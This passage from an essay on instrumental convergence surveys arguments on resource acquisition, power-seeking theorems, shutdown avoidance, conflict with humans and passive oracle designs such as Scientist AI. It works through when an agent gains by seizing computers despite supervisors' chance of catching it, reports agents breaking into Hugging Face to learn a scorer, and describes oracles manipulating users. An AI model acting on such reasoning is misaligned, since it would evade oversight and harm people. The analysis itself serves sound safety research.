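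The sign is not always so clear, because agents often have good reasons to find out about the people they work for. Information that a passenger gets carsick helps an automated taxi do its job better, and information about what users will count as a working program helps a programming agent. Information about a grader's criteria can help an agent do the task well or satisfy the grader without doing it. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, concluded that OpenAI's agents broke into the company Hugging Face in July 2026 mainly to understand how a test's scorer worked.

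Gathering information can also do harm, regardless of how the agent later uses it. An agent may read private messages to find out when someone is free for a meeting, or delete a file to see whether the backup works. Causal questions are a particular problem because answering them may require the agent to change things. The expert program that Lampinen and colleagues used set every variable, one at a time, to see what would happen. This was harmless in a simulation, but an agent that learned the strategy and applied it in a chemical plant would open each valve in turn.

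An agent that weighs the value of information against the downsides of getting it may still not avoid this, because it counts only the downsides that matter to its own goal. Developers can add a penalty for the kinds of harm they foresee, or require a person's approval before the agent intervenes in anything outside a simulation. Requiring approval causes the most delay on tasks where the agent benefits most from feedback. In the search for the melting point, someone could approve a fixed list of 999 temperatures all at once, but the ten-test strategy would need either a separate approval for each test or advance permission for any temperature the agent might choose.

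## Acquiring resources through action

A passive problem-solver works within a fixed budget of memory, computing time and money, and returns a worse answer or none at all if that budget is too small. An agent can change its budget through its actions. A software agent with a payment card, for example, could rent more computers halfway through a task.

Marvin Minsky, one of the founders of AI research, imagined an extreme case, retold in *Formalizing Convergent Instrumental Goals* (Benson-Tilsen and Soares, 2016). An AI system assigned to prove the Riemann hypothesis, an unproved conjecture that bears on the distribution of prime numbers, turns the Earth into supercomputers to search through possible proofs faster. A passive problem-solver with the same task would search on its assigned computer until its time ran out, then report whether it had found a proof.

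### When it pays to get more

The incentive to acquire resources depends on how much the agent already has and on what could go wrong. Suppose each unit of computing has the same small chance of turning up a proof. With a budget B, the probability of success is then

P(success) = 1 − e^(−B/B₀)

where B₀ is the budget that gives a 63 per cent chance. Suppose the agent can also try to get so much more computing power that it would almost certainly succeed, but there is a 5 per cent chance that somebody notices and shuts it down before it has found anything. If it tries, its probability of success is about 95 per cent.

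| Budget at the start | Success if the agent stays within it | Success if the agent tries to get more |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 B₀ | 39% | 95% |
| B₀ | 63% | 95% |
| 2 B₀ | 86% | 95% |
| 3 B₀ | 95.02% | just under 95% |

An agent that has B₀ and maximises its chance of success will therefore try to get more, while an agent with 3B₀ does very slightly better by staying within its budget. In general, trying improves the agent's chance of success if the chance of failing on the present budget, e^(−B/B₀), is greater than the chance that somebody stops the attempt. At B₀ the chance of failing is 37 per cent, so the agent would still try if supervisors caught one attempt in three. Developers could weaken the incentive by assigning a larger budget or catching more attempts. The calculation includes only the agent's chance of reaching its own goal, so it leaves out any harm to the people who were using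 those computers.

It also matters that the agent can finish a proof. Bostrom (2012), in *The Superintelligent Will*, discusses a system whose only final goal is to calculate the decimals of pi, a task it can never finish. Suppose the number of decimals grows in proportion to the budget, and the system can try to double its budget with a 5 per cent risk of ending up with nothing. Trying multiplies the expected number of decimals by 0.95 × 2 = 1.9. This holds whether the system starts with one computer or a million, so no starting budget is large enough to remove the incentive to try.

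### Why almost any goal might favour resources

*The Basic AI Drives* (Omohundro, 2008) argued that sufficiently advanced AI systems of any design would have certain "drives", meaning tendencies that are present unless somebody explicitly counteracts them. The argument starts with a goal-seeking system that finds it can achieve its goals better by modelling and improving itself. As it improves, it makes its goals explicit as a utility function and acts more and more like a rational economic agent. According to Omohundro, nearly all such systems will protect their utility function from changes and the measurement of their utility from corruption. They will also protect themselves from harm, acquire resources and use them efficiently. The claim about protecting measurement fits an agent with a goal about the world, but not an agent that maximises a reward signal, because the latter can get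 more reward by using a delusion box.

Bostrom prefers not to speak of drives, because the word suggests an inner urge. Most people file a tax return because it keeps them out of trouble that would get in the way of their other aims, and nobody would say that they have a drive to do it. His own term for the idea is *instrumental convergence*: some instrumental goals are useful for almost any final goal, so we can expect many different agents to pursue them. For resources, we can write the argument as four premises:

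1. The agent has a final goal that extends some way into the future.
2. For a wide range of such goals and situations, more resources would raise the chance of reaching the goal.
3. The agent is intelligent enough to recognise this.
4. Getting the resources sets the goal back less than having them advances it.

If all four are true, the agent has a reason to get more resources, and we can predict this without knowing its final goal.

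Bostrom thinks that intelligence and final goals can vary independently, which he calls the *orthogonality thesis*. A very capable system could, for example, aim only to count the grains of sand on an island. Matter, energy and computing power would be useful for this in much the same way as for curing a disease, since an agent can turn them into faster computers, backup systems or defences. Even an agent that cared only about its home planet could use resources from elsewhere to make better plans for the planet and guard it.

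A modest goal doesn't necessarily limit the demand for resources either. Suppose an agent has to make 32 paperclips. After making them, it could use extra resources to count them, and then to count them again. Each check adds less than the one before, but an agent that maximises expected utility will keep checking as long as this has no drawback and it has nothing better to do. A modest goal therefore limits resource-seeking only if getting resources involves some drawback or risk, as it did for the agent with 3B₀.

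Bostrom expects acquiring resources to become easier as technology improves. A single spacecraft that could copy itself might be enough to start colonising a large part of the universe. But he grants that an agent without such technology may not find it worthwhile to acquire more, and that equally powerful rivals may already have taken everything within an agent's reach.

Gallow argues in *Instrumental Divergence* that an agent won't necessarily seek resources just because they would be useful to it. People often make this inference without considering what the agent would have to give up to get them. Being a billionaire might help Gallow achieve his ends, but he is unlikely to try to become one, because it would take up time that he values more and he would probably fail. Similarly, a machine whose only goal is to bring someone a quart of milk as soon as possible has no reason to hoard resources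 or develop new technology, because doing so would delay the milk.

*Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (2026) makes much the same distinction between what would help to realise a goal and what an agent will pursue. Agents have several goals and aren't always willing to sacrifice all the others to one of them. Anyone predicting that AI agents will disempower humanity therefore has to show both that power would be useful to them and that they would accept the catastrophe to achieve a goal.

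A common reply is that a superintelligent agent could get resources with little downside. Gallow answers that a downside is just something the agent doesn't want, so we can't assume the downsides are small without assuming something about its desires. This is only partly right, because a more capable agent can acquire resources faster and with less risk of being stopped, and delay and failure are downsides for almost any goal. But if an agent objects to taking other people's computers, being more capable doesn't make taking them any less objectionable to it.

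### Taking resources from places the agent doesn't care about

Benson-Tilsen and Soares used a model to prove when an agent will take resources from a part of the world that doesn't matter to it. The model's universe has separate regions, each in some state. At every step, the agent divides its resources among the regions and takes an action in each. Some actions require certain resources, and actions can use up resources or produce new ones. The agent's utility is the sum of the utilities of the regions' final states, and it chooses the strategy with the highest total. The agent is *indifferent* to a region if every possible state of that region has the same utility.

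A *cheap lunch* is a series of actions in a region that produces new resources and eventually replaces any it uses. Building solar panels is an example, since the panels later generate the energy it took to make them. Suppose that a cheap lunch in one region would let an agent achieve more elsewhere than it ever could without outside resources. Benson-Tilsen and Soares proved that if the agent is indifferent to that region, every optimal strategy takes resources from it. An agent that leaves the region alone achieves less elsewhere and gains nothing in return, because all states of the region are equally good to it. The result also holds for an agent that cares about the region a little, if the gain elsewhere is larger than the most it could lose there.

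They illustrate this with a toy universe in which each region is a row of bits. The agent can burn a 0 or a 1, which destroys the bit and yields one unit of energy. It can also use one unit of energy to flip a bit. It tries to end up with as many 1s as possible, and 1s in some regions may count for more than 1s in others. Suppose there are two regions of four bits each. One is 0110, and the people who live there prefer it that way. The other is 0000.

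| How the agent values the people's region | What it does | People's region afterwards | Other region afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Not at all | Burns all four of the people's bits and uses the energy to flip the other four | Four burnt bits | 1111 |
| Twice as much as the other region | Burns three bits in the other region and uses the energy to flip three 0s | 1111 | One 1 and three burnt bits |

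If the indifferent agent had to leave the people alone, it could only burn two bits in the other region to flip the remaining two, and would end up with two 1s instead of four. The agent that cares about the people's region doesn't leave it alone either, because it wants 1111 there and the people want 0110. In this model, people are safe only if the agent's values for their region are close to their own.

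Benson-Tilsen and Soares reject some critics' argument that powerful AI systems would ignore us because resources are so abundant. They argue that an indifferent agent could take the Earth's energy as well as the far greater amount in space. It would leave the Earth alone only if taking the Earth's resources used up more than it gained. They consider this implausible, since sunlight alone delivers about ten million joules a day to each square metre of land.

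The model is limited because it assumes that the agent knows exactly what every action will do and stands outside the universe it acts on. Computing power can therefore enter the model only crudely. Regions in the model affect one another only through the agent's resources, whereas real regions affect one another directly. The theorem also assumes that some actions available to the agent in the region would yield resources, so it doesn't apply to a system with no effectors there.

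### Cooperation and conflict

An agent can also get resources by trading for them. Some writers have concluded that intelligent systems will behave ethically, because cooperation, like resources, is useful for almost any goal. In Benson-Tilsen and Soares's model, the agent trades and cooperates only as long as this brings it more than taking the resources by force or other means.

Shulman (2010), in *Omohundro's "basic AI drives" and catastrophic risks*, considered AI systems that might be able to overpower humanity but couldn't be confident of it. Such a system is less likely to succeed than an overwhelmingly powerful one, and it also has less reason to try. What matters is how good cooperation is for the system compared with winning and losing a conflict. If p is its probability of winning, conflict has the higher expected utility when

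p > (C − L) / (W − L)

where C, W and L are the utilities of cooperating, winning and losing.

If winning a conflict is worth 100 and losing is worth 0, a system whose needs are easy to meet might get 99 by cooperating. It would then start a conflict only if its chance of winning were above 99 per cent. Another system might value resources in direct proportion to their quantity. If people let it have 1 per cent of what it could take by force, it would prefer conflict whenever its chance of winning was above 1 per cent. Shulman therefore suggests building systems whose demands for resources people could easily satisfy, and making credible commitments that narrow the gap between the rewards of cooperation and those of successful aggression. For example, if people could convince the second system that it would get 20 per cent by cooperating, it would prefer conflict only if its chance of winning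 were above 20 per cent.

This is a good objection to applying the argument about very powerful AI to weaker systems, but it becomes less reassuring as a system grows more powerful. If a system is certain to win a conflict, it gains by fighting unless cooperation is worth at least as much to it as victory. Bostrom makes a similar point about the system that calculates pi. It may help people for as long as that is the best way to get more decimals, and destroy them as soon as it expects to get more that way. Its past cooperation would then be poor evidence of how it will behave once it is more powerful. A promise from people changes the system's calculation only if the system believes it.

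### Counting the outcomes an agent can reach

In *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power*, Turner, Smith and colleagues (2019) approached the question from reinforcement learning. Their environments are *Markov decision processes*, in which what happens next depends only on the present state and the agent's action. They asked what the best policy looks like for most reward functions, which give each state a number.

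Suppose an agent comes to a fork between two one-way roads. One leads to a single town, and the other leads to a junction from which the agent can reach any of three towns. The agent will stay in whichever town it ends up in, so only the reward there matters in the long run. If we draw a reward for each of the four towns from the same distribution, each town is equally likely to have the highest reward. Three times out of four, then, the best town is beyond the junction and an optimal agent takes that road.

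Turner and colleagues define the *power* of a state as the average, over many reward functions, of how well an optimal agent can do from there. If each reward is equally likely to be anything between 0 and 1, the single town gives an average of 1/2. The junction lets the agent choose the best of three such rewards, which averages 3/4, so the junction has more power and taking the road to it counts as seeking power.

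The argument doesn't depend on this particular distribution. Any four different rewards, such as 10, 7, 5 and 1, can be assigned to the towns in 24 ways. The highest reward goes to the single town in 6 of these and to one of the three towns beyond the junction in the other 18. Swapping the single town's reward with that of a town beyond the junction turns any assignment that favours the single town into one that favours the junction. Turner and colleagues proved that this swapping argument works in general if the larger set of outcomes contains a copy of the smaller one, and this is the sense in which they write that "most" reward functions favour the larger set.

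The tendency requires an agent that looks ahead. If the agent cared only about its next reward, the single town would be as likely to be the better choice as the junction. Turner and colleagues show that an agent that maximises its average reward over an unlimited future tends to avoid being shut down, because shutdown is usually a single state that leads nowhere else, while staying on keeps many other final states within reach. In the video game Pac-Man, for example, walking into a ghost leads to one "game over" state, while turning round keeps thousands of other outcomes within reach. Turning round is therefore best under most ways of assigning rewards to the game's states, even though most of these assignments have nothing to do with the game's usual score.

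Keeping options open can also be harmless or even desirable. The same theory suggests that a robot crossing a room will tend not to break a vase, because it couldn't undo the damage. Seeking power also doesn't always help an agent reach its goal, and in one of Turner and colleagues' environments it is a detour for most reward functions. This can happen because power is an average across goals, so a large gain for a few goals can outweigh a small loss for many.

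The theorems concern the range of outcomes an agent can reach. Turner and colleagues conjecture from them that agents will accumulate resources at the expense of others, but say they don't yet formally understand when power-seeking would disempower anyone else.

Thorstad's *What power seeking theorems do not show* examines whether results of this kind support fears of catastrophe. According to Tarsney's *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* (2025), Thorstad concludes that they don't support those fears strongly. Tarsney himself finds two main limits in the theorems. They assume a certain kind of final goal, typically a sum of rewards collected over time, and they assume a lot about the agent's situation, such as the division into regions in Benson-Tilsen and Soares's model. The theorems are therefore not enough to support claims about a wide range of goals and situations.

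The counting can also exaggerate the advantage of the junction. If the three towns beyond it differ only in the colour of their signposts, a taxi with a passenger to deliver will value them all equally, and the junction should be just as likely to be worse as to be better. Drawing a separate reward for each town makes the junction look better than it is. Turner and colleagues acknowledge in a footnote that some of the reward functions they count are more likely to come up in practice than others. Designers usually try to specify a good reward function rather than assign rewards to states at random.

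### Drawing goals at random

Gallow assumes for the sake of argument that we know nothing about a superintelligent agent's desires. He represents its desires by assigning a number to every way the world could turn out, and draws these numbers at random. No outcome is better than another on average, high and low values are equally likely, and we can't learn anything about the value of one outcome from the value of another. He then proves that, for any two options in a single decision, the agent is as likely to prefer the first as the second. This holds even if one option is to seize a country's power stations and the other is to dance.

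This result compares options only two at a time, so it need not contradict Turner and colleagues. In another of Gallow's examples, an agent can take today's prize or wait for tomorrow's, and the game ends once it takes one. Suppose there are five prizes. "Take the first" and "wait and take the third" are equally likely to be better. But the agent's favourite prize is equally likely to be any of the five, and getting any of the last four starts with waiting, so the agent will wait on the first day with probability 4/5. Acquiring money or computing power may be like waiting, because it can be the first step of many plans.

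Gallow agrees that an agent with random desires will be biased towards choices that leave it with more choices later. He also finds a bias towards options that leave less to chance. The value of an uncertain option is an average over many outcomes, so it tends to be middling, while a certain outcome is more often the best available (and more often the worst). Another bias is towards keeping its present desires. Suppose the agent can either keep its desires and then choose between two outcomes, or adopt new desires that will make it choose the first outcome. Keeping its desires gives it the better of two values, while changing them gives it a single value. If we draw all three values from the same distribution, it will keep its desires two times out of three.

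Gallow denies that these biases amount to a tendency to seek power or survive. In his example, an agent can choose a safe option, which ends the game, or play Russian roulette, which kills it with probability 1/6 but otherwise gives it the same choice again. Since playing leads to more possible choices, an agent with random desires will often prefer to play. Gallow also points out that one action can be more likely than another and still be unlikely. People who pick a number between one and a billion choose 500,000,000 more often than 456,034, but they rarely choose either. He concludes that instrumental convergence gives at best weak support to the claim that superintelligence will probably lead to catastrophe.

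Bales, D'Alessandro and Kirk-Giannini, in *Artificial Intelligence*, reply that Gallow's negative results depend on drawing desires at random, while the goals of real AI systems will depend on their designers, their training and the limits of the technology. Gallow answered similar criticism by asking which distribution he should have used instead. He chose the most natural one he could think of, to be fair to people who say that an intelligent agent could have any goal.

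This is a fair challenge to anyone who relies on complete ignorance of an agent's goals, but it also shows the problem with assuming random desires, because real goals have structure. A taxi that has to get a passenger to the station values every outcome in which she is there more than every outcome in which she isn't. If the taxi is wrecked on the way, nearly all the outcomes it values are out of reach, so it would not play Russian roulette just to have more decisions to make. If its desires were random, being destroyed would be no worse on average than any other outcome. Structure doesn't always favour acquiring resources, however, as the machine with the quart of milk shows. Bales and colleagues sensibly conclude that both sides should consider more carefully which goals AI systems are likely to have. In their example, a system that proves theorems has a straightforward reason to acquire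 resources, because it could use money to hire research assistants or pay for more computing.

Tarsney tries to work out how much we can predict about an agent without knowing what it wants. He uses finite decision trees with chance events and choices, and draws the agent's utility function at random from distributions that don't favour any outcome. He finds that power is a convergent instrumental goal under several definitions of power, though to different degrees. But he proves that no convergent goal gives a ranking of all an agent's options. In many situations, we can't tell which option gives more power unless we know something about what the agent wants.

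For example, suppose one option lets an agent choose between two outcomes. The other is a gamble that has a 1/2 chance of letting it choose among four outcomes and otherwise leaves it with just one.

| How outcomes vary in value | Choice of two | Gamble on a choice of four |
|---|---|---|
| Equally likely to be anything from 0 to 1 | 0.67 | 0.65 |
| Worth 1 with probability 0.1, otherwise 0 | 0.19 | 0.22 |

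The secure choice of two is better on average if the agent finds most outcomes acceptable, but gambling on having four to choose from is better if it finds few acceptable.

The difficulty disappears when one option gives complete control. Whatever its final goal, an agent would do at least as well with that option as with any other, because it could then bring about any outcome. Tarsney therefore concludes that instrumental convergence is more informative about agents with a good chance of getting absolute or nearly absolute power. Shulman's argument supports a similar conclusion, since conflict is worthwhile for more kinds of agent as victory becomes more certain. An agent's final goal matters much more when the agent is unlikely to get such power.

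Tarsney defends only one premise of the argument for catastrophe. The argument also requires that developers can't be confident they have removed the tendency before deploying a system, and that a superhuman agent with the tendency would do enormous harm. He is unsure how much weight to give the argument as a whole, partly because it is unclear how hard it will be to give AI agents the right goals.

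### From optimal agents to trained ones

All of these models describe agents that choose the best available option. Real AI systems learn their behaviour in training, and Turner and colleagues note that even policies that outperform people are rarely optimal in complicated environments. They expect their main conclusions to apply to learned policies too, because researchers are trying to improve those policies, but their theorems don't establish this.

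*On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence* (2022) extends some of the results to almost optimal agents. At the fork, the single town was worth 1/2 on average and the junction 3/4. If an agent always gets within 0.1 of the best possible result, the junction is still worth at least 0.65 and the single town no more than 0.5. So a small shortfall in ability doesn't change which option is worth more when the difference in power is large.

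Many trained systems fall short by much more than this, especially in situations unlike those in training. A system that has never had the chance to rent a computer may not do so even when it would help. Benson-Tilsen and Soares accept that their model can't show when an agent of limited ability would start to seek resources. They argue only that a sufficiently powerful system that roughly maximises utility would probably take the same resources if it could work out how, so a lack of ability would offer only temporary protection.

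Trained agents can also seek more resources than optimal ones would. Bales and colleagues describe a system that learned in a game to collect apples, avoid attacks by monsters, and collect shields, which helped against the monsters. When researchers put it in a game without monsters, it kept collecting shields, although this was now a waste of effort and an optimal agent would have stopped. Something that training rewards as a means can thus persist as a habit or become a goal in its own right, and the theorems about optimal agents don't cover this. People might also give an AI system the goal of acquiring power, in which case we don't need an argument from instrumental convergence to predict that it will try.

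One way to weaken the incentive is to build agents that don't maximise. Benson-Tilsen and Soares trace this idea to Herbert Simon, who proposed in 1956 that an agent could *satisfice*, or accept any plan whose expected utility is above some threshold. Suppose the system looking for a proof has a budget of B₀ and needs only a 60 per cent chance of success. Its own computer gives it 63 per cent, so it doesn't need more. But the plan to take over other computers, with a 95 per cent chance of success, also meets the threshold, and a plan to build a second, powerful agent that does maximise might meet it too. A threshold removes the pressure to acquire resources but gives the agent no reason to leave them alone. Its designers would have to add such a reason, for example a penalty for every additional computer it uses.

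## How a passive system can still change the world

A more drastic way to keep a system from taking over other people's computers is to let it only answer questions. If it has no effector that can rent a server or move money, it can't carry out a plan to do so. If its operators clear its memory after each answer, it can't build up resources from one question to the next. A person also decides what to do with each answer, and may notice a mistake before it has consequences. When a route planner displays a route through a flooded underpass, the driver can see the water and turn round.

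A passive system has substantial advantages, but people ask it questions because they intend to use the answers, and using them has effects. Even a screen that people read is therefore an effector, and a system would be completely passive only if nobody ever used its answers.

### Oracles and tools

In *Superintelligence* (2014), Bostrom discusses oracles and tools. An *oracle* is a system whose only output is answers to questions. It may still have a goal, such as answering correctly, so its keepers rely partly on confining it. A *tool* is a system whose designers did not intend it to pursue goals, like most ordinary software. Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of the charity evaluator GiveWell, had earlier proposed the idea of tool AI in an exchange with the programmer Jaan Tallinn.

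According to *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs*, Bostrom grants that oracles are easy to confine and that people can sometimes check their answers with little effort. For example, one multiplication confirms that 83 and 97 are factors of 8,051. When checking takes a lot of work, people can check a random sample, which is likely to catch frequent errors but not rare ones. If 20 out of 100 answers are harmful, checking ten at random will reveal at least one of them about 90 per cent of the time. If only one is harmful, the same check will miss it 90 per cent of the time.

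Confining an oracle leaves several problems unsolved. Engineers might forbid it from using resources outside its box, but what it counts as a resource, or as outside, may change as it learns more about the world. An oracle whose goal is to answer correctly could do better by steering its users towards easy questions, or by making the world simpler and so easier to predict. Even an oracle that does neither can help someone cause harm by answering their questions.

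Tools raise a different worry, because a very capable tool has to search for solutions cleverly, which includes planning the search. The best plan by the software's own criterion might begin with acquiring more computers or preventing people from interrupting the search. Bostrom expects such plans to appear once the software is capable enough, even though nobody gave it a goal of that kind. The software could carry out such a plan only with access to something outside its own computation, so good isolation would stop it. But isolation doesn't help if the software outputs the harmful plan as its answer, because people may then carry it out themselves.

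### Correct answers with bad effects

An answer can do harm even if it is correct and the system has no goal beyond computing it. Suppose 4,000 people drive to work every morning. They can cross a bridge and then take the motorway, or take the ring road and then go through a tunnel. The motorway and the ring road each take 45 minutes, regardless of traffic. The bridge and the tunnel each take one minute for every 100 drivers who use them. With 2,000 people on each route, everyone's drive takes 20 + 45 = 65 minutes.

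Now a route planner finds a short lane from the far end of the bridge to the entrance of the tunnel. The trip by bridge, lane and tunnel takes only 40 minutes for the first driver who asks, so the planner is right to recommend it, as it is for every later driver. But once all 4,000 drivers follow the recommendation, the bridge and the tunnel take 40 minutes each, and everyone's trip takes 80 minutes. No driver can save time by switching back alone, since each of the old routes now takes 85 minutes.

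Mathematicians call this Braess's paradox. *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs* notes that people regularly accuse real navigation services of making traffic worse, especially in Los Angeles. A driver who checks her route will find nothing wrong with it, so human review doesn't catch this kind of harm.

People also tend to check a system's work less carefully as they come to trust it after many good answers. They may have only a summary to check, and Stuart Armstrong, a researcher who has worked on oracles, points out that a summary can leave out a drawback that matters to people or make a suggestion look as attractive as possible.

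### Plans that people can't check

The best-known criticism of Karnofsky's proposal came from Eliezer Yudkowsky of the Singularity Institute, which Karnofsky had criticised for neglecting tools. In *Reply to Holden on 'Tool AI'*, Yudkowsky (2012) considered a tool that could plan better than any person. Karnofsky had sketched a program that predicts the outcome of every possible action, scores each outcome and reports the action with the best score.

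Yudkowsky replied that no program could go through all possible actions. He gave the example of the Rubik's Cube. Anyone can work out exactly what a sequence of moves will do, but researchers took 15 years to prove that some position needs at least 20 moves, and another 15 to write a program that solves every position in 20 or fewer. A planner that outdid them would have to do original computer science and write new programs, so its users would be relying on far more than a simple loop.

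Reporting the result is also difficult. Suppose the planner outputs a DNA sequence for a protein that will cure cancer. Its users can't verify for themselves that the protein will fold as predicted. They could require plans that people can understand, but then the designers have to specify what the system should aim for when it explains something to a user. Yudkowsky went through several possibilities:

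| What the system aims for | How it could go wrong |
|---|---|
| An accurate prediction of a cheap solution | A patient asks for the cheapest way to get rid of his disease. He reads that he will inevitably die soon, and kills himself. The disease is gone, at no expense, and the prediction was correct. |
| A good outcome, by the system's own definition | The system gives a false answer because acting on it will lead the user to that outcome. |
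| A happy user | The system persuades the user to take drugs. |

All these examples assume that the system chooses its answer according to what the user will do after reading it. Ordinary route planners instead score routes on a map, and separate software displays the highest-scoring one. Karnofsky had this kind of system in mind, so the examples don't refute his proposal when answers are easy to display. The examples matter more when an answer is hard to understand, because somebody then has to train the system to explain it. Developers who train it by rewarding explanations that users approve of are training it to influence its users.

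Yudkowsky did not claim that any particular failure was certain, and he admitted he had made little progress in stating precisely what people gain by approving an AI system's suggestions before anyone acts on them. The gain depends at least partly on how well those people can judge the suggestions. For example, someone who can reject a plan to seize a power station has no reason to reject a harmful protein if she can't see the harm it would do.

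### Forecasts that make themselves true

In *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025), Bengio, Cohen and colleagues point out that a forecast can change the event it predicts. Researchers call this *performative prediction*. For example, an election forecast may affect who votes.

Suppose a system announces the risk that a certain bank will fail. If the announced risk is above 50 per cent, depositors withdraw their money and the bank fails for certain. Otherwise it fails with probability 5 per cent. After the event, the system gets a penalty equal to the square of its error, counting failure as 1 and survival as 0. If it announces p and the resulting probability of failure is q, the expected penalty is

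q(1 − q) + (q − p)²

The term q(1 − q) is the uncertainty that remains even with the best possible forecast, while (q − p)² is the penalty for announcing the wrong probability.

| Announced risk | Risk after the announcement | Expected squared error |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 5% | 0.0475 |
| 30% | 5% | 0.11 |
| 60% | 100% | 0.16 |
| 100% | 100% | 0 |

Two of these forecasts, 5 per cent and 100 per cent, are self-consistent, meaning that each is correct if the system announces it. But announcing 100 per cent has no expected error, because it removes all uncertainty about the bank. A predictor that takes its own influence into account and minimises its error will therefore announce 100 per cent and cause the bank to fail. If announcing a risk of zero reassured depositors so much that the bank could not fail, that forecast would minimise error equally well.

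This is a simple version of the problem with an oracle that makes the world easier to predict. Bengio and colleagues make the same point about a system that maximises the long-term accuracy of its predictions.

A predictor can also cause failures without accounting for its own influence. Suppose developers use a system for many such banks and, after each forecast, adjust the next one to match the share of banks that failed. If the system starts at 5 per cent, it stays there. If an early version mistakenly announces 60 per cent, all the banks fail, and later versions announce 100 per cent. The same thing can happen if developers try out 20 versions on the public and keep the one with the smallest error, so a perfect record doesn't show that the forecasts were harmless.

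### Taking influence out of the score

One remedy is to score the system only when nobody has read its answer. Armstrong and Xavier O'Rorke proposed such a *counterfactual oracle* in *Good and safe uses of AI Oracles* (2017). In a simple version, a random device hides one answer in every hundred, and an automatic process later compares the hidden answer with what happened. When people read an answer, the oracle gets a fixed score regardless of the answer.

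The oracle's choice can then affect its score only when depositors never learn about the forecast. The bank fails with probability 5 per cent in those cases, so the oracle announces 5 per cent, which has an expected error of 0.0475, compared with 0.95 for announcing 100 per cent. It also has no reason to put a manipulative message in its answer, because a message that nobody reads can't improve its score.

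The design has drawbacks. Only one answer in a hundred provides a score to learn from, and people can't use that answer. A later observation must also be able to settle the question without anybody having read the answer. And the oracle describes a world in which nobody received its forecast. This suits a flood warning, because people need to know what will happen if they stay at home. It is less useful for a traffic forecast. If a road would jam with probability 90 per cent, the oracle reports 90 per cent. Drivers then avoid the road, leaving it nearly empty, and the jam forms somewhere else.

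Armstrong and O'Rorke's other design, the *low-bandwidth oracle*, limits how much information an answer can carry. If the oracle can only pick one of 16 options that people have written in advance, its answer contains four bits, which leaves little room for a clever argument or a hidden computer program. Such an oracle could choose which of 16 known drugs to test next but could not design a new one. A short answer may still have large effects. In the bank example, the harmless forecast and the ruinous one differ by a single bit. People therefore have to make sure every option on the list would be safe to act on.

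Bengio and colleagues suggest changing the question instead of the score. A user could ask how likely the bank is to fail if the system's output is deleted as soon as it appears. This works with any system that answers hypothetical questions honestly, but the hypothetical situation must be possible given what the system has learned. Otherwise its probability is zero, and calculating the answer means dividing by zero. No number is then more correct than any other, so a system with a hidden aim could output whichever number serves that aim.

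Developers can also remove the effects of predictions from training altogether. They collect a fixed set of records, such as the histories of 1,000 banks, and score the system only on how well it explains them. Those banks have already failed or survived, so no forecast can change what happened to them. But developers then can't use people's reactions to improve the system during training, or choose between versions by how well each does in public. Companies often rely on such feedback to make their language models more helpful.

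### Scientist AI

The main current proposal for a powerful passive system is *Scientist AI*, from a group led by Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of deep learning. The group describes it as a system for understanding the world rather than acting in it. It would have two parts, a world model and an inference machine.

The world model produces theories about what causes what. Shorter theories start with more weight, as in AIXI's mixture of programs, and each theory's weight then changes according to how well it explains the data. The model also has to separate the truth of a statement from the fact that someone made it. If the data include the sentence "AI will never surpass humans", the model can treat it as certain that somebody wrote it, but must consider different explanations for why: the sentence may be true, or the writer may have been mistaken or had a reason to lie. A language model that learns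 to continue human text does not have this separation built in.

The inference machine takes a question and a possible answer, and returns the probability that the answer is correct. In principle, it averages over all the theories according to their weights. No computer can do this exactly, so a neural network learns to approximate the result, partly from examples that the world model generates. Such examples are useful in Go, for instance, where the rules fit on a page but playing well requires a large network, which can train on as many simulated games as its developers can run.

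Scientist AI is supposed to be cautious because it averages the predictions of competing theories. Suppose two theories explain the data equally well, but a proposed experiment has a 40 per cent chance of causing a serious accident according to the first and no chance according to the second. An ordinary neural network might rely on the second theory alone and estimate the risk at zero. Scientist AI should estimate it at 20 per cent. If people allow only experiments with a risk below 1 per cent, they will reject this one.

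Bengio and colleagues want to use the system as a *guardrail*, which checks the actions of other AI systems and blocks those that are too risky. They also want it to help scientists by proposing the experiments that would best distinguish between competing theories. If people ran those experiments and added the results to the system's data, it would get much of the benefit of choosing its own data.

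The safety argument starts from the claim that an AI system must have intelligence, ways of affecting the world, and goals to be dangerous in the way agents are. Scientist AI would have intelligence, but it could affect the world only through the probabilities it gives, and its training would give it no goals. It would also have no memory between questions, so the same question would always get the same answer.

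For each question that doesn't assume something impossible, the data and the initial weights determine exactly one correct probability. The training objective reaches its optimum only when the system gives that probability, so a perfectly trained system could not choose an answer based on the effects it would have. More computing power would bring a real system closer to this ideal, so Bengio and colleagues expect Scientist AI to become safer as it grows. By contrast, they think current training methods make larger systems more prone to deception.

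This guarantee holds only in the limit of infinite computing power, so every real system will fall short of it. Bengio and colleagues compare the search for good theories to mapping the world's mountains with only an altimeter. The explorer can't be sure she has found every peak unless she visits every spot. If the system misses the one theory that predicts an experiment is dangerous, it will underestimate the risk and may do so confidently.

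A theory might also contain a hidden agenda. Bengio and colleagues consider this unlikely because a goal would make the theory longer. Ten extra bits would reduce its initial weight by a factor of 1,024, and the theory would probably predict less well too. This is a good argument against goals that don't help explain the data, but it is weaker against a theory that is short and accurate partly because it contains an agent. Bengio and colleagues say the threat needs more research.

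Bengio and colleagues say that the guardrail must be at least as capable as the system it checks, or that system could find ways around it. *On the Impossibility of Separating Intelligence from Judgment (2025)* argues that a Scientist AI could not reliably block every harmful prompt to a more powerful agent. The design also does not prevent misuse, since a weapon designer could ask straightforward questions and get honest answers. Bengio and colleagues would have a second copy of the system check whether an answer is too dangerous to release, but they say laws and treaties are also necessary.

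In 2025 this was still a research plan. Researchers had tried the methods for finding theories only in particular domains and with short theories. As a first step, Bengio and colleagues planned to turn an existing language model into a guardrail. The full system would need training from scratch, because a model that has learned to imitate people may have picked up human aims.

### A formal argument for honest predictors

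Bengio founded the non-profit LawZero in 2025 to develop this approach. He and several other researchers there have since published a more mathematical version of the safety argument in *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (Bengio, Richardson and colleagues, 2026). They call a predictor *disinterested* if it has no stake in which outcomes its predictions bring about.

Under this approach, developers must label every piece of training data either as a fact, such as a direct measurement, or as a claim that a named source made at a certain time. They then train the predictor only on this fixed dataset. They must not reward a version of the predictor, or select it over another, because of what happens when people use it. They may record what happens and include it in the data for a later training run, where it counts as one more observation to explain.

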